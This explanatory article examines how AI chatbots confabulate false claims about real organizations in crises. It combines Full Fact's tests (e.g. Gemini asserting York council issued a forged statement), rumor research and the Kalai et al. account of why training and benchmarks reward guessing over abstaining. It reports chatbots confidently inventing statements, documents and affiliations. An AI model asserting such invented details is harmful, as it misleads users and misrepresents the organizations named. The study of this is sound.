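# How AI confabulations about real organizations spread during wars and crises

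## What counts as an AI confabulation about a real organization

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok sometimes make false statements about real organizations, such as councils, airlines and broadcasters. Many researchers call these errors hallucinations. Others prefer the term confabulation, meaning a fluent, specific and false statement that a model produces without anyone intending to deceive. The problem is worst in wars and disasters, when many people want facts that no reliable source has yet published and an invented detail can pass for news.

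A case from York, in the north of England, shows the error outside a war or crisis. In 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began putting neutrally worded questions to several chatbots about claims its reporters were checking. Asked about flags, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, low-cost Google model, answered that City of York Council had published statements about recent flag displays, describing the flags as distressing and, in some people's eyes, "racist, exclusionary and rooted in imperialist history". The council had published no such statements.

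Full Fact's *No evidence that viral image supposedly showing York council statement on flags* (2026) reports that an image of the supposed statement had been on X since at least June 7, under a logo that does not resemble the council's crest. When a local MP called it AI misinformation, the person who had posted it seemed to agree, adding that it was still "a legitimate talking point." So a forger probably wrote the sentence, and the model then asserted that it came from the council. The council's leader, Claire Douglas, had said something somewhat similar in September 2025, when she remarked that flag-flying stirred memories of racism and persecution for some residents. Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and reported that the Gemini website debunked the same claims. That affects how many ordinary users would have seen the error, but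 the answer was still false.

### Confabulation, misinformation, disinformation and rumor

The term "confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes the false memories that some patients with brain damage report sincerely and confidently. In the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency, the term covers confidently stated false content that may mislead users, as well as answers that contradict the prompt or the model's own earlier text. Some commenters had complained to NIST that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human traits to software. "Confabulation" is open to much the same complaint, but it at least avoids suggesting that the model perceives something or lies. In *AI Gossip*, the philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) prefer "bullshit," in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk without concern for truth.

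Researchers also disagree about the limits of the concept. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 first authors, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. The distinction seems right, because a model that answers "I don't know" or "nobody has confirmed this" is abstaining. That may be unhelpful, but it warns the reader, whereas a confident error gives no cue to check.

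Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for a narrower class of errors. They put the same question to a model in many equivalent phrasings, with varied instructions and settings. If any version produces the correct answer, the model had the knowledge but misapplied it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" even though they know it was Noah. They call the error a confabulation only if every version produces a confident error. About ten rephrasings are enough for a fairly stable label. The test is useful to engineers because changing the prompt can often fix a semantic illusion, while missing knowledge has to be supplied. It is less useful to someone who asks once, on a phone, during an air raid, and cannot tell which sort of error the answer contains, so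 the broader meaning suits the harm better.

Intent separates confabulation from disinformation, which is false information that someone makes or spreads to deceive or do harm. Definitions of "misinformation" vary more. *Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a Council of Europe report, limits it to false information that people share without meaning harm, and NIST likewise ties it to unintentional falsehood. Others use it for any claim that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the motive. That sense is more convenient here, and it makes confabulation a kind of misinformation. A confabulation is not disinformation when the model produces it, but it can become disinformation later if someone who knows it is false posts it.

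Shao (2025) gives the broad definition in *Beyond Misinformation*, an essay that argues for treating AI hallucinations as a category of their own. Misinformation scholars usually explain falsehoods by what people know and want, but a language model offers no such motives to study. Shao instead explains hallucinations by weaknesses that have to line up, like the holes in slices of Swiss cheese: gaps and errors in the training text, a way of generating text that favors the probable over the true, and checks too weak to catch a plausible mistake before it reaches the user. Shao also arranges false claims in a ring according to how much control people had over them. Deepfakes made to deceive are on the high-control side, and hallucinations are on the opposite side because a user supplies the question but nobody chooses the false detail.

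The York answer does not fit neatly on this ring. A person apparently controlled every word about the flags, but the claim of publication came from the model. The scheme works better when applied to each claim than to a whole episode. One might also object that "nobody intended it" understates the responsibility of companies, since they decide how to train a model and where to deploy it. Shao's framework can accommodate this objection because it spreads agency across a network of people and machines. The essay reports no experiments, and its suggestion that hallucinations persuade by their fluency and authoritative tone is a proposal for research. But it does identify a practical difficulty for fact-checkers, who often work by finding out who started a falsehood and why, since no such person is behind a pure confabulation.

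Rumors also differ in that they may be true. DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, describe them as "unverified and instrumentally relevant information statements in circulation," which people use to make sense of uncertain or threatening situations. In the week after the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima, one rumor was that the Allies had destroyed the city with a fine gasoline mist. Another was that the bomb had released energy by splitting small particles. The second was correct, but it was still a rumor because the people passing it on had no secure evidence. The sociologist Jean-Noël Kapferer, quoted in *Misleading Ourselves* (2024), emphasizes that official sources have neither confirmed nor denied the claim. By that standard, the York image stopped being a rumor once the council publicly denied it, however many people kept sharing it.

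Unlike a rumor, which may prove true, a confabulation is false from the start, and it can exist in a single chat window that nobody else sees. It becomes a rumor when the user repeats it to people who care about it and cannot check it. The survey *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) classes a debunked rumor as misinformation or disinformation depending on its source's intent, but a chatbot has no intent.

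### Five kinds of false claim

False claims about organizations fall roughly into five kinds, which differ in what the organization would have to deny. The examples all come from Full Fact's trial.

| Kind | Example | What the organization would have to deny |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | Gemini 2.5 Flash: City of York Council published statements calling flag displays distressing | Having said it |
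| Wrong identity or affiliation | Gemini 2.5 Pro: a video of a Gujarati community event in Blackburn showed the viral Handforth Parish Council meeting of December 2020 | Being the body shown |
| Invented conduct | Grok: a Manchester City Council lease notice was evidence that preparations for what became Number 10 North began before Andy Burnham's election as an MP | Having done it |
| Invented document | ChatGPT: the Israeli outlet N12 first posted, on October 26, 2024, a clip that in fact showed a fire in Glasgow | Having issued it |
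| Wrong involvement in an event | ChatGPT: a clip from a video game, in which a fighter jet is shot down, showed Israeli missile defences at work | Having been there |

These categories overlap. The York claim could equally go under documents, since the forged statement circulated as an image of a notice. But the categories differ in how easy they are to refute. A reader can look for a supposed post that has a date and a publisher. A supposed statement with no date or place is harder to refute because, as Full Fact noted, one can hardly prove that a large organization never used particular words in any forum. The Manchester answer is hard to refute for a different reason, because it cited a real lease notice that had nothing to do with the matter. A reader who followed the reference would have found a genuine council document.

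Denying a statement that an organization really made also counts as confabulation, because it misrepresents the organization as much as inventing a statement does. Grok, for example, wrongly denied that Reform UK, a political party, had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which. Given a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Nothing in this process checks whether the council issued a statement, so the word "statement" is likely to follow "the council said in a" whether or not one exists. The same process produces many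 true sentences. Models invent details instead of leaving them out largely because of how developers train and test them.

A model's training data end at a date called the training cutoff. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, the company released that model on June 9, 2026 with training data that ended in January. The data were already about five months out of date at release, and the gap grows for as long as people use the model. In the York case, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025, well before the earliest known copy of the image, so the model cannot have learned the forged wording in its original training. The wording must have come from the question, a link or a web search.

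The usual remedy for the cutoff is retrieval. The system fetches web pages or posts and gives them to the model along with the question, and the model writes its answer from both. But it still generates that answer token by token, and the pages may be wrong, contradictory or deliberately planted.

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The system usually picks tokens with some randomness, which developers can adjust through a setting called temperature. Small changes in phrasing can also affect the answer, as can memory features, which Krueger and Osler point out let a chatbot adjust its replies to what it has stored about each user. Retrieval may also bring back different pages on another day. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times* reports a study in which identical prompts to 2024 and 2025 versions produced consistent results in only about 73%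 of cases. Wording seems to vary much more than correctness does. When Kim and colleagues compared answers from Llama models across different settings, the text matched exactly only 34% of the time, while the label for the type of answer agreed 85% of the time.

An organization's press officer may hear of a false answer, put the same question to the same chatbot, and get a correct one. That does not show that the person who reported the false answer made it up. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a more reliable approach, in which the charity's staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. In the 22 questions they scored by hand, they found only a handful of clear inconsistencies.

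### Why organizations are a special case

People give weight to claims that carry the name of an organization they trust, and forgers exploit this. TechRepublic's *Fake UK Council Posts Show the Power of AI Misinformation* describes fabricated posts, made to look like City of York Council announcements, that asked residents to house asylum seekers or fill potholes themselves. When a chatbot attributes an invented statement to the same council, the statement gains the same authority by accident.

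Official language is also easy to imitate. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses provoked confabulation, a method from clinical research in which people get a question they cannot answer and answer it anyway. One such answer, about Roth IRAs (a type of American retirement account), invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals using only terms from financial regulation. An invented council notice or military communiqué can sound right in the same way, and readers do not reliably catch the error. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems, either because they miss the signs of error or because they rate the system's judgment above their own.

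People can ask an organization whether a claim about it is true, which they can't do with most subjects of false claims. York's council told Full Fact that it had never published the wording, and that settled the matter about as well as anything could. But this required an office with staff to answer and a fact-checker with time to ask. A hospital under bombardment may have neither, and in a war many people will not believe a ministry's denial anyway.

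A confabulation can harm the user as well as the organization. Krueger and Osler compare some chatbot output to gossip, because the party under discussion is absent and cannot object. Shao cites the case of Air Canada, whose own chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. The customer lost money as a result, and the dispute went to a Canadian tribunal.

### Where the subject stops

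Deliberate fakes, including deepfakes and state propaganda, fall within this subject only where a model repeats them or adds to them. The subject therefore includes Gemini's claim that the council had published the statement, but not the forged York image on its own. Published figures often combine deliberate fakes with confabulations. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, examined 112 items and judged that 46 had substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific harms, among them social unrest and damage to health. The sample includes fabricated audio and manipulated images as well as false statements from chatbots, so the 46 cannot count as a measure of harm from confabulation.

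*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

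## Why rumors form when official information is missing

A false answer about a hospital or an airline does less damage when readers can check it. In the first hours of an attack or a disaster they often cannot, because no reliable source has published the facts yet. Researchers were studying the rumors that fill this gap long before chatbots existed. The dissertation *Three Essays on the Role of Social Media in Social Crises* reports that when gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008, people flooded the police control room with incorrect reports of explosions at leading hotels, including the J. W. Marriott.

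Official information can be missing because nobody knows the facts yet, because officials hold them back, or because the news cannot get through. After an earthquake struck Bihar, in northern India, in January 1934, people in Calcutta heard about it the same day but took two more days to grasp the scale of the destruction because communications were down. Information can also be missing amid heavy news coverage if the coverage leaves out local details. Many residents surveyed after the 2007 wildfires in Southern California complained that the mainstream media did not give them local information in time. Starbird and colleagues (2016) write that scholars generally agree that rumors arise when people are uncertain and anxious and formal sources are silent or slow. Fine, Nord and colleagues (2025), in *Rumors on the agenda*, advise avoiding information vacuums in a crisis.

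### The basic law of rumor

The best-known theory of rumor dates from the Second World War. Two American psychologists, Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, set it out in *The Basic Psychology of Rumor*, a 1945 paper that Schramm (1954) reprinted in the anthology *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*. They proposed that rumors about a subject circulate in a group in proportion to its importance and its ambiguity in the members' lives. In a book of 1947 they turned this into a formula:

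R ~ i × a

Here R is the amount of rumor in circulation, i is the importance of the subject to the people concerned, and a is the ambiguity of the evidence about it. The sign ~ means "varies with," so the formula does not give a number of rumors.

Because the formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, the product is zero if either factor is zero. People do not spread rumors about an unclear question that nobody cares about, or about a vital one whose answer everybody can see. For example, people in a besieged town might wonder whether its only hospital has closed. If importance is 9 out of 10 and ambiguity is 8, the product is 72. If the hospital then broadcasts live from its open emergency ward, ambiguity might fall to 1 and the product to 9, a drop of seven eighths. If the factors were added instead, the total would fall from 17 to 10, or by only about two fifths. These scores are invented,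 since the formula comes with no scale for either factor.

Allport and Postman held that ambiguity could come from missing news, from conflicting stories of equal credibility, or from distrust of the people who supply the news. After Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government published an official report of the losses. On February 20, 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether they believed it, and 68% thought the losses were greater or much greater than the report admitted. President Roosevelt denied this in a broadcast three days later, but he removed the doubts of only some of his listeners.

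In their account, people pass rumors on partly for emotional reasons. A frightened person who hears that the whole fleet is gone now has a reason for the fear, and telling a neighbor relieves some of it.

### How stories change as people retell them

To study how a story changes as people retell it, Allport and Postman projected a picture for an audience while six or seven volunteers waited in another room. Someone gave the first volunteer, who couldn't see the screen, about twenty details of the picture. The first volunteer told the second, the second told the third, and so on, while the audience compared each version with the picture. The volunteers were describing something they had never seen, as are most people who repeat a war rumor. More than forty groups took part, including students, army trainees, hospital patients and police officers.

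As people retold the stories, they became shorter, which Allport and Postman called leveling. In eleven experiments, about 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, with the fastest losses at the start. The remaining details became more prominent, which they called sharpening. For example, the odd word "remonstrating" passed unchanged through one whole series of retellings, and a single figure in one picture became four.

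The third change was assimilation, in which the story shifted toward what the tellers already expected. In the retellings, a drugstore in the middle of a block moved to the corner, kilometers became miles, and explosives in a Red Cross truck became medical supplies. Volunteers always completed a theater sign that broke off after "Loew's Pa" as "Loew's Palace." Prejudice had the same effect. One picture showed a white man holding a razor while arguing with a Black man, and in over half the experiments that used it, the last volunteer said the Black man was holding the razor.

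Allport and Postman conceded that their laboratory experiments differed from ordinary rumor in five ways. The volunteers were more cautious in front of an audience, were told to be accurate, could not ask questions, retold the story almost immediately, and had no personal stake in it. Allport and Postman argued that all of these differences except the ban on questions should have made the laboratory versions more accurate than real rumors.

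Field studies have not always supported that. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumor in a girls' school where the principal had abruptly removed four students from class. The rumor connected the girls with some missing examinations, and they found no distortion of it. Peterson and Gist, who studied public excitement over the murder of a 15-year-old babysitter, saw the story grow as people added details about the prime suspect's marriage and his absence from a party. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani describes both studies in the encyclopedia entry *Rumor* and sensibly reconciles the findings by suggesting that each item may get shorter while new items accumulate around it.

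### Objections and revisions

The evidence for the formula is weaker than its fame suggests. Allport and Postman adapted it from Douglas McGregor's earlier work on how people make predictions, without counting rumors, and Shibutani wrote that the exact relationship "has never been demonstrated." The school experiment offers some support, because the planted rumor traveled far more when the issue was important to the students. But uncertainty was widespread in both cases, so the comparison supports the importance term but does not test whether the two terms multiply.

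In 1953 the psychologist Chorus proposed adding people's critical sense, c, as a factor that reduces rumor: R ~ i × a × 1/c. The hospital question still scores 72 when c is 1, and it scores 36 when c is 2. Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk?*, a critical history of the field, doubts that gullibility explains much. People believe rumors to varying degrees, and some pass on a story they only half believe.

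Importance proved hard to measure, since people may not be able to say how much a rumor matters to them. In *Anxiety and Rumor*, Anthony (1973) studied anxiety instead, introducing rumors into four groups of eight people who had scored either high or low on a standard anxiety questionnaire. The anxious groups passed the rumors on more. But the groups rated the topics as about equally important, so anxiety seems to be a separate influence and a poor stand-in for importance. *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission* (Walker and Beckerle, 1987) also linked anxiety to spreading rumors, in an experiment with 24 students waiting to retake an examination orally. The half who watched a classmate fail repeated rumors more eagerly than the half who looked over easy sample questions.

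The psychologist Ralph Rosnow combined this work into a theory with four factors: uncertainty, anxiety, personal involvement in the outcome, and credulity, meaning belief in the rumor. People tend to pass on what they find believable, though they check plausibility less when they are very anxious. Rosnow and colleagues also found that students at a college where a murder had taken place passed on almost twice as many rumors as students at a neighboring college. That fits the involvement factor, but the murder also raised anxiety and uncertainty.

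Donovan's own, more basic objection is that the formula treats ambiguity as a property of the evidence, whereas people partly create it. One source for this argument is Knopf's study of American race riots between 1967 and 1969, which traced much of the ambiguity around an incident to the existing conflict. In a war, a ministry can publish a precise and accurate statement about an event, and people on the other side may find the event as ambiguous as before.

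### Evidence from earthquakes, wars and tweets

Some of the earliest field evidence comes from the Bihar earthquake. Prasad (1935), in *The Psychology of Rumour*, argued that an unexplained change leaves people with a nagging sense of incompleteness, which they try to relieve by filling in what is missing. According to one rumor, the Ganges had vanished during the earthquake and left bathers stuck in the sand. The psychologist Leon Festinger later pointed out that such rumors circulated outside the devastated area, not inside it. Allport and Postman's formula can explain this, because people inside could see the damage for themselves. Festinger thought instead that people outside felt afraid, saw nothing to justify the fear, and took up stories that did. This case doesn't show which explanation is right, because the two groups differed both in what they felt and in what they could see. Western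 psychologists were slow to take up Prasad's work, and *When social psychology became less social* (Bordia and DiFonzo, 2002) examines that delay.

Robert Knapp classified wartime rumors that a Boston newspaper column and two national magazines had gathered. Among 1,000 rumors from all parts of the United States in 1942, 66% expressed hostility toward some group, 25% expressed fear and 2% expressed a wish, while 7% fitted none of these classes. Real institutions were frequent targets. According to one story, the Army was wasting whole sides of beef. After a coal ship sank by accident near the Cape Cod Canal, New Englanders said that an American ship had been torpedoed with thousands of nurses aboard. A collection like this is good evidence of what rumors were about but poor evidence for a law about how much rumor circulates, because it does not record how many people heard each story, and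 readers who report rumors probably choose the striking ones.

The most direct test on social media is by Oh, Agrawal and Rao (2013), in *Community Intelligence and Social Media Services*. They took 3,500 tweets from each of three crises: the Mumbai attack, Toyota's vehicle recalls of 2010, and a shooting at a Seattle café in 2012. Student coders marked whether each tweet was a rumor and whether it had certain other features, and a regression then estimated how each feature related to the odds of being a rumor with the others held constant. A ratio of 4 means that the odds were four times as high. These are the figures from the draft in *Three Essays on the Role of Social Media in Social Crises*:

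| Feature of the tweet | Mumbai | Toyota | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clear source | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Personal involvement | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Anxiety | 1.4 | 1.6 (not significant at the 5% level) | 1.3 |
| Questions or doubts about the content | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.2 (not significant) | 0.9 (not significant) |

Some of the fourfold difference between tweets with and without ambiguous sources must come from the coding definitions. The coders counted a tweet as a rumor if it was relevant, concerned a person, object or situation, and gave no person, source, context or data to support it. They counted its source as ambiguous if it gave no external source or expressed doubt about one. Because these tests are nearly the same, they undermine the apparent finding that a missing source matters far more than anxiety, which would reverse the usual finding of older research. The smaller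 ratios for involvement and anxiety are more trustworthy and agree with Rosnow's theory, but they concern only which tweets were rumors, not how many people repeated them.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to chatbots. Tweets with ambiguous content were mostly questions and expressions of doubt, such as asking how many attackers there were, and were no more likely than other tweets to be rumors. Tweets without a source often read like news reports, for example "more hostages at the Cama hospital."

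### Rumor as improvised news

Shibutani, who studied rumors among Japanese Americans in the wartime internment camps, argued that when the demand for news exceeds what official channels supply, people pool what they have seen and heard, argue over it, and settle on the most plausible account. He called the result "improvised news." His focus was on how a group explains a situation it doesn't understand, whereas Allport and Postman had studied how people distort a message. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) draws on Shibutani's idea and describes rumoring as a natural collective behavior that helps people cope with anxiety and uncertainty.

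The two theories agree on much, including that censorship and broken telephone lines should increase rumor, but they differ on how accurate rumors are. Allport and Postman concluded that a rumor is "never under any circumstances a valid guide for belief or conduct." Shibutani argued that accuracy depends on the state of the group. When excitement is mild, people judge reports critically and can end up reasonably close to the truth. When it is intense, as in a catastrophe, they accept whatever suits the prevailing mood. Caplow's study of American soldiers in the South Pacific supports Shibutani's claim about mild excitement, because many reports became more accurate as they spread. Soldiers dropped details that officials denied and stopped listening to people who had been wrong before.

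In 1990, after Iben Browning predicted a massive earthquake in the region for that December, researchers surveyed a random sample of 1,042 households in Memphis, Tennessee. *Testing Shibutani's Prediction Of Information Seeking Behavior In Rumor* (2001) reports that people who used formal sources more also used informal ones more, as Shibutani had expected. One might expect the opposite if rumor merely stood in for missing official news. A second analysis of the same survey, *Information Seeking Behavior in Collective Surges*, found that people's networks of relationships were an important influence on how they sought information. Both analyses concern a forecast that gave people weeks to ask around, so they may not describe the first hour of an air raid.

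Group problem solving does not describe every rumor. In 1969 a story spread that Paul McCartney of the Beatles had died three years earlier and been replaced by a double. Donovan recounts that believers and skeptics stayed in separate camps instead of reasoning their way to a shared account.

### A machine that always answers

None of these studies involved chatbots, so applying the theories to chatbots is an inference. In the formula, the letter a stands for the ambiguity of the evidence, but people act on the ambiguity they feel. The two usually move together, and the live broadcast from the hospital ward would lower both. A confabulation lowers only the ambiguity people feel. If someone in the besieged town asks a chatbot about the hospital and reads that the hospital moved its patients to a named school at six in the morning, they may feel almost certain, even though the evidence is no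 better than before.

If the chatbot's answer lowers felt ambiguity to 1, the formula's product falls from 72 to 9, and the person who asked probably has less reason to speculate. But the neighbors still have importance at 9 and ambiguity at 8, and they want the kind of detail the chatbot gave. The formula includes the demand for a story but not the supply. That was a reasonable omission in the 1940s, when the people who wanted a story were mostly also the ones who made it up. A chatbot can supply one without any anxiety of its own. In the Twitter study, open questions were no likelier than other messages to be rumors, while confident reports with no source often were. A chatbot can turn the first kind of message into the second. Rosnow's credulity factor adds to the problem, since people are more willing to repeat what they believe.

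Chatbot answers also differ from spoken rumors in how much detail they keep. If the laboratory results carry over, a spoken rumor that began with twenty details has about six left after half a dozen retellings. A chatbot's answer can circulate as a screenshot, which preserves every name, time and number. The answer is also conventional from the start, because a model that favors probable words fills gaps in the facts much as the volunteers filled in "Loew's Palace." Its account of an evacuation will resemble others that people have read about. Readers may well take the exact hour and the name of the school as signs that somebody checked. If they pass the story on by word of mouth, though, leveling should still occur, and the neighbors may hear only that the hospital has moved.

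On Shibutani's view, the main loss when people rely on chatbots is the group's own scrutiny. Caplow's soldiers could learn whose reports to distrust, but a chatbot's private answer reaches the neighbors as a finished report, before the group has proposed and rejected explanations. If several people ask chatbots the same question and get conflicting answers, they might become suspicious, or they might just be more confused. The Memphis survey gives some reason for optimism, because people who are hungry for information tend to consult several kinds of source, and a chatbot may be only one of them.

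An experiment could settle much of this by putting volunteers through a simulated emergency without official news and randomly assigning them to a chatbot that confidently gives a false answer, one that replies that nobody has confirmed anything, or no chatbot. Researchers would then measure how certain each person felt and how many other sources they opened, and have them pass the story from person to person, as in Allport and Postman's experiments. If the reasoning above is right, people with the confident chatbot should feel surer without being better informed, search less, and pass on more specific details. Letting some volunteers discuss the story in groups before retelling it would test Shibutani's view, since discussion should remove some of the false details, at least while people stay calm. If people who got the confident answer searched as much as those who got no answer, the idea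 that a confabulation satisfies people's need for information would be wrong.

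## Why language models invent details about organizations

When someone asks where a besieged hospital has moved its patients, chatbots often give a time and the name of a school even though nobody has confirmed a move. Researchers can now explain much of this behavior, but they have mostly studied it using birthdays, basketball players and film titles, so applying their results to hospitals and councils requires some inference.

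Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the fullest explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all in the wrong season. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, working without web search, each gave a different false title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, though ChatGPT named the right university and was one year off on the dissertation's date.

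### Producing valid statements and recognizing them

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which can continue any passage with likely text. During post-training, developers adjust the base model to answer questions and follow instructions. Kalai and colleagues explain the errors from each stage separately.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" shows that, in pretraining, learning to produce only valid statements is at least as hard as learning to judge whether a statement is valid, because a system that produced only valid statements would already have separated them from the invalid ones. If nothing in the training text distinguishes a person's true birthday from a false one, a model cannot reliably produce the true one.

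The proof uses the language model as a classifier that labels statements valid or erroneous. Suppose a subject has |V| valid statements and |E| plausible errors, with |E| much larger than |V|. Half the items in a test set are valid statements, sampled in proportion to their frequency in the training text, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The classifier labels an item valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.

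This procedure can go wrong by accepting an error to which the model gives a high probability. Any single error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces this one with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often. The procedure can also go wrong by rejecting a valid statement to which the model gives a low probability. In a well-calibrated model, statements below the cutoff take up the same share of the output as they do of real text. Valid statements cannot fill that share, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so errors fill most of it. Either way, a mistake on the test implies about twice as much error in the output:

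err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of the test that the procedure gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often real text contains them. If the procedure gets 10% of the test wrong and the other two terms are tiny, at least about 20% of the model's output is false.

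Base models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that make valid and invalid forms easy to tell apart. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), uses photographs of pets to illustrate the difference between such patterns and arbitrary facts. With enough examples, a program can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to tell a pet's birthday from a photograph.

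A model learns the patterns of an official announcement well, including its tone, its layout and the phrase "a spokesperson confirmed", but the spokesperson's name and the hour of the evacuation are arbitrary. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned researchers that chatbots invent references to documents in its archives. Catalogue numbers are a clear example of the same mix, since their format is regular but their digits could be anything.

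### Why facts that appear once set a floor

A model can memorize an arbitrary fact if the training text repeats it often enough, and large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will lack the fact it needs. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will belong to a new species is about 20%. This is because a sighting picked at random from the notebook can stand in for the next bird, and in 20 cases out of 100 no other entry would match it.

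The same reasoning applies to facts in a training corpus. If 20% of its birthday facts appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthdays in future text will be ones the corpus never contained. A calibrated base model produces birthdays for such people as often as real text does, but it has to guess them, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorized the facts that appear once, but their share helps estimate how often it will need a fact the corpus lacks.

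The idea first appeared in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), without user questions or the option of abstaining. The 2025 version includes both. With a probability of at least 99%, it guarantees

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions allows. For birthdays |E| is 364. With 100 million examples and sr at 20%, the second term takes off about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, which leaves a floor of 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples the third term is 90%, and the bound guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing for a yes-or-no question, where there is one wrong answer and the second term alone is 2. (Kalai and colleagues prove a separate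 result for questions with few options.) In other words, the floor applies to "Which school took in the patients?" and not to "Did the hospital move?"

The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, that users' questions have the same mix as those in the text, and that each fact has one standard wording. Real conditions are worse on all three counts, so Kalai and colleagues expect more errors. The mix of questions surely matters most in a crisis, when people ask about events after the training cutoff, which are absent from the training text. But the theorem treats correct answers as random and independent of one another, which can overstate errors about organizations because facts about them often follow patterns. Most city councils meet on weekday evenings, for example, so a guess about one of them will often be right. An error rate below the theorem's minimum on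 such questions would not contradict it.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) provides some direct evidence for the link. In its controlled simulations, the hallucination rate rose from near zero in an approximately straight line as the share of facts seen only once in training grew. To test the role of calibration, Miao and Kearns also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus. The models became less well calibrated, and in some cases their hallucinations fell by half. The theory predicts this, since δ is subtracted from the minimum hallucination rate. However, such simulations leave out most of the complexity of a real corpus.

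Later theory has mostly made the conditions for the 2024 bound more precise. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the bound becomes uninformative when the corpus is too large relative to the number of statements it does not contain, and that Kalai and Vempala needed an extra assumption about how probabilities are distributed to remove this dependence on corpus size. The paper also derives new lower bounds.

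None of these minimum error rates makes confabulation inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of questions and a calculator that answers what it can and otherwise replies "I don't know." It never errs, but it is badly calibrated in their sense, because people seldom decline to answer in real text. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and noticeably less so afterward. So the theory of pretraining explains where the guesses come from, but not why developers have failed to train them away.

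### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers keep language models in the position of a student taking a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Such a student should never leave a blank. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its grading instructions suggest that an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

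Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right school. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and declining to answer scores 0, so the model does better by guessing. This would be true even if its chance were 1%. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and the model does better by declining. A model with an 80% chance of being right would still do better by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

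The general rule is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. Answering then beats abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (although the paper prints 2) and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the threshold in the instructions, as some school examinations do, and to build it into the established benchmarks. They think one more specialized hallucination test would do little while dozens of others still reward guessing.

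OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its small models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model scores higher if only accuracy counts. The table shows how the scores per 100 questions change when wrong answers lose points.

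| Points lost per error | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A program that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

A penalty of a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking of the two models. With a penalty of one point, both would score lower than a program that abstains on every question. This comparison is a little unfair because the models weren't told about a penalty and might have abstained more if they had been. SimpleQA is also difficult by design, so these error rates don't represent everyday use.

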